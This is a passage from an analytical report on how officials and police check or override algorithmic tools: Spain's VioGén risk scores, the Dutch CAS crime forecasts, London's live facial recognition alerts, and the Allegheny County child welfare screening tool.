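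The audit offers little help on this, because the ministry never gave Eticas access to its data. Eticas used public court records on 126 women who were killed between 2009 and 2019 after reporting their attacker. These records did not contain VioGén scores, so Eticas used protection orders as a substitute and treated the 71 women without an order as cases the system had missed. But judges issue these orders, and their decisions could differ from the VioGén score.

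Eticas found that 48 of 100 mothers had received an order, compared with 6 of 21 women without children, and concluded that VioGén systematically gave childless women lower scores. The records contained no scores, so they cannot establish this. The group of women without children is also so small that three more orders would have raised its share from 29 to 43 per cent. Most of the killings happened before the H-scale came into use in March 2019, so the audit is also a weak test of that scale.

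Eticas cautioned that it could not generalise from its results. It found the 31 women it interviewed through a survivors' foundation, and only seven lawyers completed its questionnaire. Over 80 per cent of the women reported problems with the VioGén questions, and 35 per cent did not know their risk level. These results are more useful as evidence of how false or incomplete information can enter a score than as a measure of how often this happens.

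### VioGén 2

The 2025 protocol took effect on 30 June that year, together with a new platform, VioGén 2. The ministry abolished the risk level "not appreciated" because some women with that rating had later suffered serious attacks. The lowest level is now "low". A new category, "supervised", covers certain complex or high-risk cases that officers continue to monitor for a time before closing them. Officers must tell each woman her risk level and the main indicators behind it, which gives her a chance to point out a mistake.

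Sanz Gallardo sees the reform as an attempt to widen human oversight. The reform may help officers gather better information, but they can still only raise the score, not lower it. She describes the reform's aims but does not report results.

An increase in low-risk cases after the change may reflect only the new label, because cases in the level that no longer exists now count as low risk. That level held 45 per cent of active cases in 2021. A useful evaluation would compare repeat attacks before and after the change among women with similar answers on the form, and count how often officers raised the score. That count should be easy to obtain, because the software assigns a level before officers change it.

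## The Netherlands: crime forecasts and the officers who interpret them

The Dutch police used forecasts at a greater distance from the people affected than Spanish officers do with VioGén, who have usually met the woman whose risk they are assessing. The Dutch Crime Anticipation System (CAS) estimated where and when crimes such as burglary would happen, and police managers used the results to plan patrols. The managers did not work with the software themselves but relied on intelligence officers, back-office staff who were supposed to explain the forecasts and eventually replaced them with their own judgement.

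### Coloured squares on a map

The police hired three data scientists in 2012 to start the project. Waardenburg (2021), in *Behind the scenes of artificial intelligence*, explains that the American program PredPol inspired them. The police built their own version to avoid sharing sensitive data with a company and to control which variables it used. CAS covered frequent crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary, robbery and car theft, because the method needs many past examples.

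The data scientists divided the country into squares of 125 by 125 metres. They took three years of records for each square and described its situation at two-week intervals, using 47 variables. Of these, 28 concerned crime, such as the time since the last burglary, and 19 concerned the population, such as the average house price. The data scientists also noted whether the crime had occurred in each two-week period. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to calculate the probability of a crime:

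p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₇x₄₇))

Here x₁ to x₄₇ are the facts about a square, b₁ to b₄₇ are the weights of those facts, and b₀ is a starting value. The software finds the weights that best fit the past records. If the sum in the inner brackets is −5, the probability of a burglary is about 0.7 per cent. If a recent burglary adds 1 to the sum, the probability rises to about 1.8 per cent. Every week, CAS recalculated the probabilities and coloured the squares above certain thresholds, with darker colours for higher probabilities.

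The team left out data about individuals to prevent profiling. But Vice (2020) pointed to population indicators such as the numbers of one-parent households, benefit recipients and non-Western immigrants. If such variables lead to more patrols in poor or immigrant neighbourhoods, residents may experience something much like profiling.

The Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry, *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, lists fewer variables: recent incidents in or around a square, and the number of people living nearby whom the police had suspected of that type of crime. The police may have dropped the population variables, or the public description may be simplified. The number of known suspects still depends partly on where the police have looked before. In *Policing*, a survey of research on police technology, Dean Wilson describes the resulting danger of a feedback loop, in which past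 police activity attracts more patrols, which produce more data about the same places. The danger is smaller for burglary, since victims report it whether or not a patrol was nearby.

CAS is no longer in use. The police piloted it in Amsterdam in 2014 and introduced it nationally in 2017, according to Vice, then phased it out from 1 December 2025. The Algorithm Register attributes this to one of the force's regular evaluations but includes no findings, so it is unclear whether accuracy, cost or fairness was the reason. In *De politie has to show restraint but seems to be unable* (July 2026), the digital rights group Bits of Freedom still accused the police of using CAS to turn innocent civilians into suspects. That complaint was out of date. CAS also marked places rather than people, although anyone in a marked square might have met the police more often.

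### From a list to a recommendation

*In the land of the blind, the one-eyed man is king* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) is a study of how intelligence officers at a police station in a large Dutch city worked with CAS. From October 2016 to April 2019, Waardenburg spent 565 hours observing a department of about 15 people and did some of their work herself. She also interviewed 33 people, including data scientists and police managers.

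Before CAS, the intelligence officers searched databases on behalf of colleagues who had no direct access. The job had low status and required little education. After a trial of CAS in five cities, evaluators from the police academy recommended that the intelligence officers prepare the forecasts for managers. They would update the forecasts, for instance after a burglar's arrest, add information such as common methods of crime, and explain why a crime was likely in a particular place. The data scientists, who worked in a different building, thought the intelligence officers could do all this without understanding the model, and one said they "just get the maps".

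At first the intelligence officers acted as messengers. Each week they clicked through 42 four-hour periods for each of four types of crime, 168 selections in all, and copied the forecasts into a Word document. They did not know what managers needed and feared omitting a forecast that might come true, so they listed everything. Managers found the lists too long and too vague to use.

The intelligence officers then became interpreters, who tried to learn how CAS worked and what the managers wanted. They came to understand police work much better, but they could not work out why CAS had marked a particular square red. Eventually they became curators and substituted their own judgement for the forecasts. This practice had support beyond the station. Towards the end of the fieldwork, intelligence officers at regional and national meetings also spoke of the need to replace forecasts.

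The intelligence officers had this influence because the map was opaque. To shorten a list, they needed reasons to keep some items and drop others. The map did not include any, so they looked for reasons in police databases and in what their colleagues knew. Once they could explain where crime was likely without CAS, a coloured square added little. The managers never really looked at the map, so they could not easily tell whether a recommendation followed it.

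The managers formally kept their authority over patrols, but in practice they had less room to judge the advice, partly by their own choice. One told an intelligence officer, "You lost me at http." The data scientists also lost influence, because their model had no effect on a patrol when someone replaced its forecast. The intelligence officers gained standing and knowledge of police work, the opposite of the deskilling that police officers often fear from new technology, according to Wilson.

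### An avoidable form of opacity

Waardenburg writes that CAS used so much data and produced so many forecasts that its reasoning was opaque in practice, even to the data scientists. This is surprising for a logistic regression, which has one weight for each variable. A person with the weights and the data for a square can calculate how much each variable contributed to the forecast. For *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support in High-Stakes Public Sector Decision-Making* (2018), Veale, Van Kleek and Binns interviewed 27 people who worked on such models for public bodies in five countries. Some tax agencies could build more complex models but often preferred methods like logistic regression, because they had to explain the logic to colleagues.

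In Burrell's terms, the intelligence officers' main problem was probably a lack of training and access rather than the complexity of the model. Waardenburg's own experience supports this. She knew nothing about AI when she began her doctorate, but she came to understand the system well after telephoning one of the police data scientists and asking him everything she wanted to know. The intelligence officers met the data scientists only about twice a year. The police could have arranged more meetings, or shown them the main variables behind each coloured square.

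That would have solved only part of the problem, because the evaluators had asked for the causes of a predicted crime, which the weights do not supply. A high weight for recent burglaries shows that burglaries tend to cluster, but not whether poor locks or an easy escape route attracts the burglars. One of the data scientists suggested that intelligence officers might think of drug users and houses with bad hinges. Such an explanation could be right, but an officer who offered it would be guessing unless she had evidence from that neighbourhood.

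The ethnography also does not measure whether the intelligence officers' choices were better than the forecasts. The officers could use recent information that CAS lacked, but they may also have given too much weight to dramatic incidents. To compare the two, the police could have recorded both sets of predictions before each week began and counted the crimes that followed. Patrols may prevent crimes in the places they visit, so a fair comparison would also need some randomly chosen predicted squares where the police made no special effort.

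### A colleague in Amsterdam, a cage in Berlin

The same kind of software can leave officers more or less freedom, depending on the organisation that adopts it. Meijer, Lorenz and Wessels (2021), in *Algorithmization of Bureaucratic Organizations*, compared crime forecasting by the Amsterdam and Berlin police. In Amsterdam they found room for professional judgement and described the system as an "algorithmic colleague". Berlin had more hierarchical control, which they called an "algorithmic cage". They attribute the difference to the organisations and the people in them.

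Their comparison suggests that forecasts do not always remove discretion. But it covers only two cities, which used different systems, so it cannot fully separate the organisation's influence from the software's. "Room for professional judgement" can also mean several things. In the station Waardenburg studied, the staff who prepared the advice had much of that room, and a patrol officer who received a finished recommendation might not have noticed any.

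Waardenburg, Sergeeva and Huysman (2020), in *Predictive policing ontcijferd*, observe that Dutch patrol officers may or may not take the predictions seriously. Wilson cites similar research from Britain and Philadelphia. Officers in one British force doubted that the forecasts were accurate or useful and worried about the software's effect on the craft of policing. In Philadelphia, some officers were suspicious of a forecasting program while others found it helpful.

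### Advice that officers already agree with

In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) tested how Dutch police officers respond to recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The two-by-two experiment independently varied whether the recommendation agreed with the officer's own intuitive judgement and whether it came with an explanation.

Officers in the experiment trusted and followed the recommendations more when these matched what they already thought. This is evidence against the fear that officers will follow automated advice uncritically, and it suggests that they could catch some bad advice. But officers who are wrong may reject good advice for the same reason, and a forecast is most useful when it corrects a mistaken belief. The pattern resembles selective adherence, in which people ignore automated advice that contradicts their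 beliefs. Explanations had no detectable effect on trust.

The finding about explanations has two limitations. A good explanation should increase trust in sound advice and reduce trust in poor advice, and these effects could cancel out in an average. The officers were also responding to a mock system, with no victim or supervisor to face afterwards. Still, the experiment offers little support for the idea that explanations alone will make officers accept unwelcome forecasts.

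### When a system is good enough

Data professionals, the police employees who build and maintain such systems, make choices long before a forecast reaches a patrol. Fest, Schäfer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Data Professionals in the Police*, interviewed 21 of them in the Dutch force and observed four online meetings of their professional community. Most were highly educated but had little experience of police work, and they had been in their jobs for less than two years on average.

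The data professionals interviewed reported a great deal of freedom. Managers often could not say in technical terms what they wanted, so the data professionals suggested something and the managers usually agreed. Privacy officials and lawyers were available for advice, but none of the data professionals remembered checking an interpretation of the rules with them before building it into a system. Nearly all knew the force's own quality framework for big data but did not use it regularly.

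Fest and colleagues focused on the decision that a system is good enough for a trial or regular use. Twelve interviewees conceded that most cases had no agreed standard, such as a minimum accuracy. One had made a dashboard that turned green when a system was accurate enough. When the researchers asked how he had chosen that threshold, he admitted that data scientists "just kinda make up" such things.

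Even an agreed minimum could mislead if it used the wrong measure. A police modeller told Veale and colleagues that his forecasts of road collisions looked almost 100 per cent accurate to senior managers, because very few of the 40 million records involved a crash. But only 20 per cent of the collisions he predicted happened. Burglary forecasts have the same problem, since a map that predicted no burglaries would be correct for nearly every square in nearly every week.

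Of the 18 data professionals who discussed the matter, 15 considered user satisfaction the most important test of their work. It is a sensible measure of whether a tool saves time. But if officers prefer advice that confirms their own opinions, as in the Selten experiment, they could be more satisfied with a system that gives them no new information than with a more accurate one that conflicts with their views.

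The data professionals cared about privacy, fairness and the risk of discrimination, and several mentioned the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which an automated system had wrongly flagged parents for fraud. Yet they tended to place responsibility elsewhere. Eighteen of the 21 pointed to the complexity of the organisation, where managers, colleagues or users shared the decisions and might catch mistakes. Twelve felt less responsible while a system was still an experiment. About half felt distant from citizens, and some put off questions of public values until later in development.

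Some of this distance was real, because most of the interviewees worked at least partly on supporting technology, such as speech transcription software, that affects citizens indirectly. Fest and colleagues see the distancing as a symptom of a new occupation whose responsibilities the police had not yet defined, and do not accuse the interviewees of bad faith. Their interviews give a good picture of how data professionals justify their choices, but cannot show how often those choices harmed anyone.

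### What analysts read into reports

A forecast or crime analysis also depends on how people turn incidents into data. Waardenburg found that Dutch patrol officers sometimes adapted their work on the street to the data they would have to enter afterwards. In *Adding Government to Proof*, Leese (2025) looked at what analysts do with police reports. He spent a week in a Swiss cantonal police department and conducted 19 interviews there between March 2023 and May 2024.

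Officers in this department wrote much of each report in their own words, partly because it might have to stand up in court. Analysts needed categories they could count, so they designed a new form with more checkboxes. The department mostly abandoned the idea because it feared that officers would refuse to use the boxes or would tick them carelessly. Some analysts had doubts too, and one said the form would show little more than which officer had ticked which box and when.

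The analysts therefore had to extract the data themselves. When someone asked for information on suicides and attempted suicides by jumping, they found no such category. A senior analyst searched for words such as "bridge", "tower" and "height", but if a patrol reached a bridge after the person had left, the report might contain only a street address and a note that the officers had found nobody. So the analyst also had to know which places in the city people were likely to jump from, and search for those addresses.

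This is experience-based judgement within a codified information system, and it can also correct errors in the records. When analysts studied sexualised violence, about a quarter of their data came from reports in which the officer had described the offence but had not ticked the box for it, so an analyst who relied on the box would have missed those cases.

Because patrol officers in this department could still write freely, analysts had more room to interpret their reports. Two competent analysts could choose different search terms and arrive at different totals. Leese points out that the data analysts extract by hand exist only for the task in question, so they have to start again for the next request. Unless the analyst keeps the search terms and the selected reports, a manager who receives the total cannot check it.

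### Who answers for the advice

A resident who wants to know why patrols keep driving down her street would have trouble finding out who decided this. The patrol officers can point to their orders, and the manager can point to the recommendation. The intelligence officer may have followed the map or replaced it. The data professionals can say that their system only advises and a person always decides.

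That last reply assumes that the person can judge the advice. The Algorithm Register describes, under "human intervention", how intelligence staff combined the output of CAS with other police information to make a recommendation. This is human oversight on paper, but in the station Waardenburg studied, the intelligence staff could not see how the model worked. The managers trusted them to deal with it, and the data scientists thought the staff needed only the maps. Each group had some reason to rely on another, much as the people who handled Linda van der Giesen's complaint assumed that the earlier steps had gone well.

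When intelligence officers replaced a forecast, they overrode CAS in a way that was hard for anyone else to detect. Their choices could be biased in the same way as the model's forecasts, since the officers consulted many of the same police records. A court can examine whether an officer had grounds to stop someone, but it will rarely have reason to ask why the patrol was in that street.

Constables who chose their own routes seldom had to justify them to anyone, so the older arrangement was not necessarily more accountable. Intelligence officers at least worked in the same station as the managers they advised, and those managers could complain when the advice was useless, as they did about the long lists.

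Analysts who gain discretion can still be held accountable for how they use it, but the police have to arrange this. They could store each forecast beside the recommendation that followed, with a sentence explaining any difference. A supervisor could then compare both with later crime reports and see whether certain neighbourhoods received extra patrols without good reason. Fest and colleagues propose a code of conduct, quality control and an explicit division of responsibilities for data professionals.

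In March 2026, a Dutch official told the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, for its *AI Justice Atlas Netherlands*, that the authorities must understand how their systems work, be able to explain them in court and audit their use. An audit of only the CAS software would have missed the role of the intelligence officers, who often used their own judgement to decide what the managers read.

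## London: officers who check facial recognition alerts

The Dutch police managers hardly looked at the crime map and relied on others to interpret it. Officers in London who work with live facial recognition see the system's output themselves, as two pictures of what may be the same person. They often have only seconds to decide whether a colleague should stop someone in the street.

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a list of people the police want to find. In a retrospective search, investigators take an image from a security camera or phone after a crime and compare it with stored custody photographs. The Metropolitan Police, or Met, tested the live version ten times between 2016 and 2019 and now uses it routinely.

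### From a face to a stop

A deployment goes through these steps:

1. Officers compile a watchlist, mostly from custody photographs. It held between 306 and 2,401 entries in the last six trials, and now has about 17,000.
2. Cameras on a van or a lamppost film people as they walk past. Software turns each face into a template, a numerical description of its features.
3. The software compares this template with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score between 0 and 1.
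4. If a score reaches a threshold that the police have set, the system sends an alert. Otherwise it deletes the template.
5. An officer compares the two images and decides whether the match is credible.
6. If it is, officers nearby look for the person, using a description over the radio or an image on a handheld device.
7. They stop the person, ask for proof of identity, and decide whether to make an arrest.

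A score of 0.6 only ranks a pair of faces as more alike than a pair that scores 0.5. It does not mean there is a 60 per cent chance that the match is right. A higher threshold produces fewer false alerts, but the police miss more of the people they are looking for.

The officer cannot find out which features produced the score, because the algorithm is a complex commercial product. This matters less than it did for the Dutch intelligence officers, who had nothing to compare with a red square on the map. A London officer can compare the faces herself without knowing how the software did it, and an identity check usually settles the question within minutes. But she gets this feedback only on the alerts she accepts, so if she wrongly rejects one, the wanted person walks on and nobody finds out.

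### Forty-two alerts

*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers the last six facial recognition trials, held in Stratford, Soho and Romford between June 2018 and February 2019. Fussey and Murray observed all six, sitting with the officers in the control room, usually a van, and following what happened in the street. The system produced 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray excluded three that came before the street teams were ready and one repeat, leaving 42.

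Officers rejected 16 of the 42 alerts and judged 26 credible. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the other 22 and found that 14 were the wrong person and eight were the right one.

Nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected. At best, all 16 alerts were wrong. In that case, leaving aside the four lost people, officers caught 16 of the system's 30 wrong alerts, slightly more than half, and let the other 14 through. This raised the share of correct matches from 21 per cent (8 of 38) to 36 per cent (8 of 22).

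The officers were supposed to accept a match if, on the balance of probability, it was more likely right than wrong. If they had judged this well, more than half of the people they stopped should have been correct matches. Even if all four lost people had been correct matches, the share would have been only 12 of 26, or 46 per cent.

Some press reports overstated the failure. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrote that four out of five people identified as possible suspects were innocent. This figure counts people as innocent if officers rejected their alerts or lost track of them, although nobody had established who they were. Thompson also reported that the Met attacked the findings. The force had received a draft beforehand and chosen not to reply.

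A correct match could also lead to a pointless stop. One of the eight people had already been through the courts and was no longer wanted, but the watchlist was out of date. An officer cannot catch this kind of mistake by comparing two faces.

### Why officers let wrong matches through

Officers accepted every alert until midway through the third trial. They had been told at briefings that an alert was never sufficient proof of identity, but at one briefing an officer also called the system "100% effective" at spotting people on the watchlist. Rejections became more common after the first one, and officers rejected 16 of 37 alerts in the last four trials. This is far more disagreement than the 5 per cent reported for VioGén in Spain, so the officers were not simply following the computer.

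Officers often had little time to check an alert. In Stratford, the street team stood so close to the cameras that the person flagged walked past them a few seconds after the alert. In Soho, the radio and the tablets failed, so an officer jumped out of the van and chased a man across Leicester Square. A later look at the pictures showed that this man and the one on the watchlist had different coloured eyes, and that only the one on the watchlist had moles on his face.

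Long periods without alerts may have had a similar effect. The second Stratford trial produced one alert in ten hours. It matched a woman to an entry for serious firearms offences, and officers rushed to find her, but she was the wrong person. One case cannot establish that officers are more willing to accept an alert after a long wait, but Fussey and Murray suggest measuring whether they are.

In Romford, the Met gave street officers handheld devices to check matches a second time. The devices received alerts at the same time as the control room and also displayed matches below the threshold. Street officers never rejected a match that the control room had accepted, but they often stopped people whose matches it had rejected or was still considering, so the second check only added stops.

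At the last trial, street officers themselves decided to stop five people. Two were wanted, including one whose match the control room had already rejected. The other three were not wanted, and one of them was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him and led him by the wrists to a side street. The control room judged his match not credible, but only after they had stopped him.

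Having two officers in the van did not guarantee two independent checks. In Soho, one officer was starting to think a match was wrong because the ages looked different, but his colleague had already left to stop the man, who turned out to be wanted. When the officers disagreed, the practice in London was to intervene. The European Union's AI Act generally requires two people to confirm such a match separately, but such a rule would achieve little if one officer's judgment were enough for a stop.

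### Suspicion that starts with the computer

Fussey, Davies and Innes argue in *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (2021) that facial recognition "frames" and "primes" suspicion. A constable's suspicion begins with an alert suggesting that somebody on a police list is in front of her, rather than with her own memory of a wanted man. She then interprets the face with that suggestion in mind.

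The researchers combined the London observations with a separate study of the South Wales Police, whose trainers told operators to ignore the similarity scores. Operators often read high scores aloud anyway, and in London a high score sometimes tipped the decision towards a stop. Some officers also considered the offence listed on the watchlist, which has no bearing on whether two faces match.

Priming did not work on everyone. At the 2017 Champions League final in Cardiff, where many of the watchlist photographs were of poor quality, the system sent 2,632 alerts and officers judged only 78 credible. During another deployment, an operator who kept getting false alerts came to distrust the system, while colleagues elsewhere in the city were using it to make arrests.

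Fussey and colleagues prefer the term "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition, because officers shape the result by choosing who goes on the watchlist, where to put the cameras, how high to set the threshold and whom to stop. In Soho, officers tried to add local "characters" known for antisocial behaviour to the watchlist.

The threshold probably mattered more than the officers' comparison of the faces. The Met kept it at 0.55, as the supplier recommended. Fussey and Murray list the scores for the 37 alerts in Soho and Romford, which makes it possible to see what a threshold of 0.61 would have done:

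| Similarity score | Alerts | Rejected by officers | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 to 0.60 | 30 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 0.61 and above | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The higher threshold of 0.61 would have prevented all nine wrong stops and 15 of the 16 alerts that officers rejected at these four trials, but it would also have missed two of the eight correct matches. Because this threshold comes from the same 37 alerts, it might do worse on new ones.

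Fussey and colleagues find it paradoxical that people choose the threshold, yet the higher they set it, the more cases the algorithm decides before any officer sees them. Discretion moves from the officer in the van to whoever sets the threshold, much as it moved to the software designers in the Dutch student grant office.

### Ten false alerts in a year

The system has become far more accurate since the trials. South West Londoner reports from deployment records that 87.5 per cent of alerts were false in 2020, compared with 0.56 per cent in 2025. In the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces, and its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) attributes 962 arrests to the technology.

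The system gave ten false alerts that year. Officers spoke to six of the people flagged and did not stop the other four, according to Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* adds that eight of the ten were Black. Ten cases are too few to compare error rates between ethnic groups reliably, and the comparison would also require the ethnicity of everyone the cameras scanned. The Met says that independent tests found no statistically significant bias, but others dispute this analysis.

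From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tried fixed cameras in Croydon, which officers could monitor remotely. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 24 operations, 470,000 faces, 173 arrests and one false alert. The Met plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026).

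### The police's case

The Met describes the technology as a "real-time aid" that helps officers find people, and says a person checks every match. Its head of facial recognition, Lindsey Chiswick, told reporters that officers had identified all ten false alerts as incorrect and that no false alert had ever led to an arrest, according to The Straits Times' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*.

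There is a good argument for this. An officer in the street can look at the person, ask questions and examine documents, while a Polish job counsellor or a Dutch intelligence officer could not check a computer's output this way. An alert that is right more than 99 times in 100 is also a better reason to approach someone than many officers have had for a drug search.

But six of the ten people learned of the mistake from a police officer who had approached them, so the human check protected them from arrest but not from being stopped. In Soho in 2018, however, a false match did lead indirectly to an arrest, when officers stopped a man and found that he was wanted for something else.

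An alert can also affect the second check, as Shaun Thompson's case shows. Near London Bridge in February 2024, the system matched Thompson, a Black community worker, to a watchlist picture of his brother. Officers asked for his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest when he refused. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes although he had shown them several identity documents. If so, they gave the alert more weight than the documents, which were better evidence.

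### What accuracy leaves for the checker

At an error rate of 0.56 per cent, about one alert in 180 is false. An officer who handles ten alerts a shift would see a false one about once every 18 shifts, so she has fewer errors to correct than the officers in the trials, and much less practice at correcting them.

The errors that remain are probably also harder to spot. In the trials, officers could dismiss some alerts at a glance because the two people differed in sex or ethnicity. A better algorithm removes most of these alerts and leaves those involving people who look alike, such as brothers.

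The officer also has good reason to trust the system over her own judgement of a match. Among 1,000 alerts, about six would be false. If she rejected 20, at least 14 rejections would be mistakes, and each would let someone on the watchlist go. Accepting nearly every alert is therefore sensible as well as easy, which makes automation bias hard to distinguish from sound judgement.

The Met could measure the difference by adding test alerts to ordinary shifts, using pictures of volunteers who resemble one another, and cancelling each test before officers stopped a passer-by. This would give officers practice and show how many false matches they catch. Without such a test, the Met has only the ten real cases, in which officers let four people pass.

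Some officers are unusually good at this task. The Met has a unit of "super-recognisers", chosen for their memory for faces, but in the trials it used them mainly in the street rather than to check alerts. The unit's founder, the former detective Mike Neville, complains in New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) that software has sidelined them. He found that people had made about 80 per cent of the Met's 10,431 identifications from images of unknown suspects in the year to March 2025. These identifications did not come from live alerts, and the figure does not show how many of them were made by super-recognisers. The Forensic Science Regulator has questioned whether super-recognisers' work has a sound scientific basis.

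However accurate the system is, officers still have to decide what to do about a correct match. Big Brother Watch (2025), a civil liberties group, objected that most of the people flagged were not wanted for arrest. At a deployment in Victoria in May 2026, officers questioned a man and let him go, because the alert concerned restrictions a court had imposed on him. They had to find out whether he was breaking them, which they could not do by comparing two photographs.

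### The courts and the planned law

In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Fussey and colleagues argued that the court's formulation left out the discretion officers also exercise when they confirm a match.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, brought a similar challenge to the policy the Met adopted in September 2024, and lost in April 2026. According to the High Court of Justice's *Press Summary* (2026), the policy allows deployments only at crime or missing-person hotspots, for protective security, or where intelligence suggests that a wanted person will appear. Senior officers must authorise each deployment and assess whether it is proportionate. The claimants objected that the policy let "operational experience" help to define a hotspot. The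 judges read this as the evidence-based experience of the force as a whole, "a far cry from the 'hunch'" of an individual officer, and so were reassured that system knowledge governed the decision.

The claimants' case concerned where, why and against whom the police may use the cameras, and did not challenge the policy's proportionality. The judges therefore did not have to decide how well officers check alerts. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also notes that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered.

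Britain has no law written specifically for police facial recognition. The government consulted on one from December 2025 to February 2026 and received 13,845 responses. It plans to include rules in a Police Reform Bill and to create an independent body that can pause deployments, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Meanwhile, it is increasing the number of vans available to police forces from 10 to 50, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*. Big Brother Watch wants the expansion to stop until the safeguards are in place, and argues that codes of practice offer little legal accountability when the police breach them.

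The police would also have to show evidence from independent tests that the technology does not discriminate by age, gender or race. Tests of the software alone would not reveal whether officers are quicker to accept a false match for some groups than for others. There is also reason to examine how officers use matches. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* describes an official inspection of retrospective searches, which found that investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers wrongly thought it did or were unsure.

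## Allegheny County: call screeners and a child welfare risk score

The Metropolitan Police would have to plant test alerts to find out how many false matches its officers catch. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, a software fault accidentally created a similar test. From August 2016 to December 2017, some of the risk scores that staff saw when handling reports of child neglect were wrong. Researchers later compared the staff's decisions with the scores they should have seen. The results are unusually good evidence that people who check an automated system can keep their own judgement.

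### From the call to the score

If a teacher or relative calls the county's hotline to allege that a child has been abused, such as through physical or sexual violence, state law requires an investigation. About four in five reports concern other matters, such as neglect, truancy or a parent's drug use, and staff can choose whether to investigate these or close the case.

The call screener asks about the incident and the family, checks the names against county records and adds other people in the household. She then runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which the county's Department of Human Services (DHS) introduced in August 2016. It searches hundreds of data items on the people involved, including earlier child welfare reports, criminal history and use of public mental health services, and produces a score from 1 to 20. The screener makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who can see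 both the report and the score and makes the decision. Allegheny County DHS (2024) reports more than 80 decisions a day. The investigators who visit families never see the score.

The first version combined two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the county closed the case. The other estimated the chance that the child would go into foster care within two years if the county investigated. The screen displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report. Later versions dropped the model that predicted new reports, because people can report a family repeatedly for reasons other than serious abuse or neglect.

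If a child scored 18 or more on the foster care model, the software marked the case as a "mandatory" investigation. Despite the label, a supervisor could still close the case if she documented her reasons.

DHS publishes detailed documentation of the model online but told its screeners little about it, so that they would not adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports that staff had learned how to run the tool, but few could recall hearing which facts it used or how much each counted. One screener asked a researcher to explain the tool to her.

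### A fault that separated deference from agreement

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, analysed 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate. Staff investigated about 45 per cent of cases in both periods, but they chose different kinds of cases. Among those that met the threshold for a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent.

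That increase does not show whether screeners deferred to the tool. Suppose a screener hears about a neglected toddler, finds three earlier reports in the records and sees a score of 19. The earlier reports raise the score and also worry the screener. She will probably recommend an investigation whether she weighs the facts herself or follows the score.

The fault broke this connection. For some families, the software counted zero past events when the records contained several. The score changed, but the caller's account and the records that the screener could open herself did not. If two families both appeared with a score of 12, and one of them should have had an 18, a screener who followed the number would treat them alike. A screener who judged the cases herself would investigate the second family more often, and this is what De-Arteaga and colleagues found:

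| What the screen showed | Cases | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score too low | almost 60% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | Score correct or too high | about 30% |
| Mandatory investigation | All cases with this label | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Label shown in error | 57% |

Investigators' later decisions support the screeners' choices. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 per cent of the others.

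The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Screeners investigated 57 per cent of the cases that were mistakenly labelled mandatory. Below the highest scores, they treated families with inflated scores much like families whose scores were correct. They may have deferred to the tool, or the errors may have been too small to notice. They may also have thought it safer to investigate a family unnecessarily than to miss a child in danger.

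Among families that should have had the mandatory label, screeners investigated about the same share regardless of the score they saw, even when the foster care score was more than 12 points too low. This is hard to reconcile with the rise from 58 to 71 per cent after the county introduced the tool. Perhaps the tool led screeners to study the records more closely in general, or perhaps there were too few badly wrong scores to show a difference.

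All of these comparisons have limits. A "correct" score is only what the tool would have produced without the fault, so a screener who agreed with it was not necessarily right about the child. Most of the wrong scores were close to the correct ones. The errors depended on what was in a family's records, so they were not randomly distributed across families. The averages may also hide individual screeners who followed every score.

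Published override rates for the mandatory label vary widely. De-Arteaga and colleagues' figures imply that staff closed 34 per cent of the cases that carried it. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) implies 39 per cent for December 2016 to November 2018. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) gives 21 per cent, but it counts children rather than reports and uses corrected scores instead of those shown on the screen. Even the lowest figure is about four times the 5 per cent reported for VioGén. The fault shows that staff tended to override the label in the right cases.

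### Why the screeners' judgement survived

The most important reason was probably that the screeners had information the tool lacked. Kawakami and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. The staff said they decided whether to override a score mainly based on the details of the allegation. In one case, the score seemed high because the tool had included a father who was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, it was low because the tool did not account for a visiting relative whom the caller considered dangerous.

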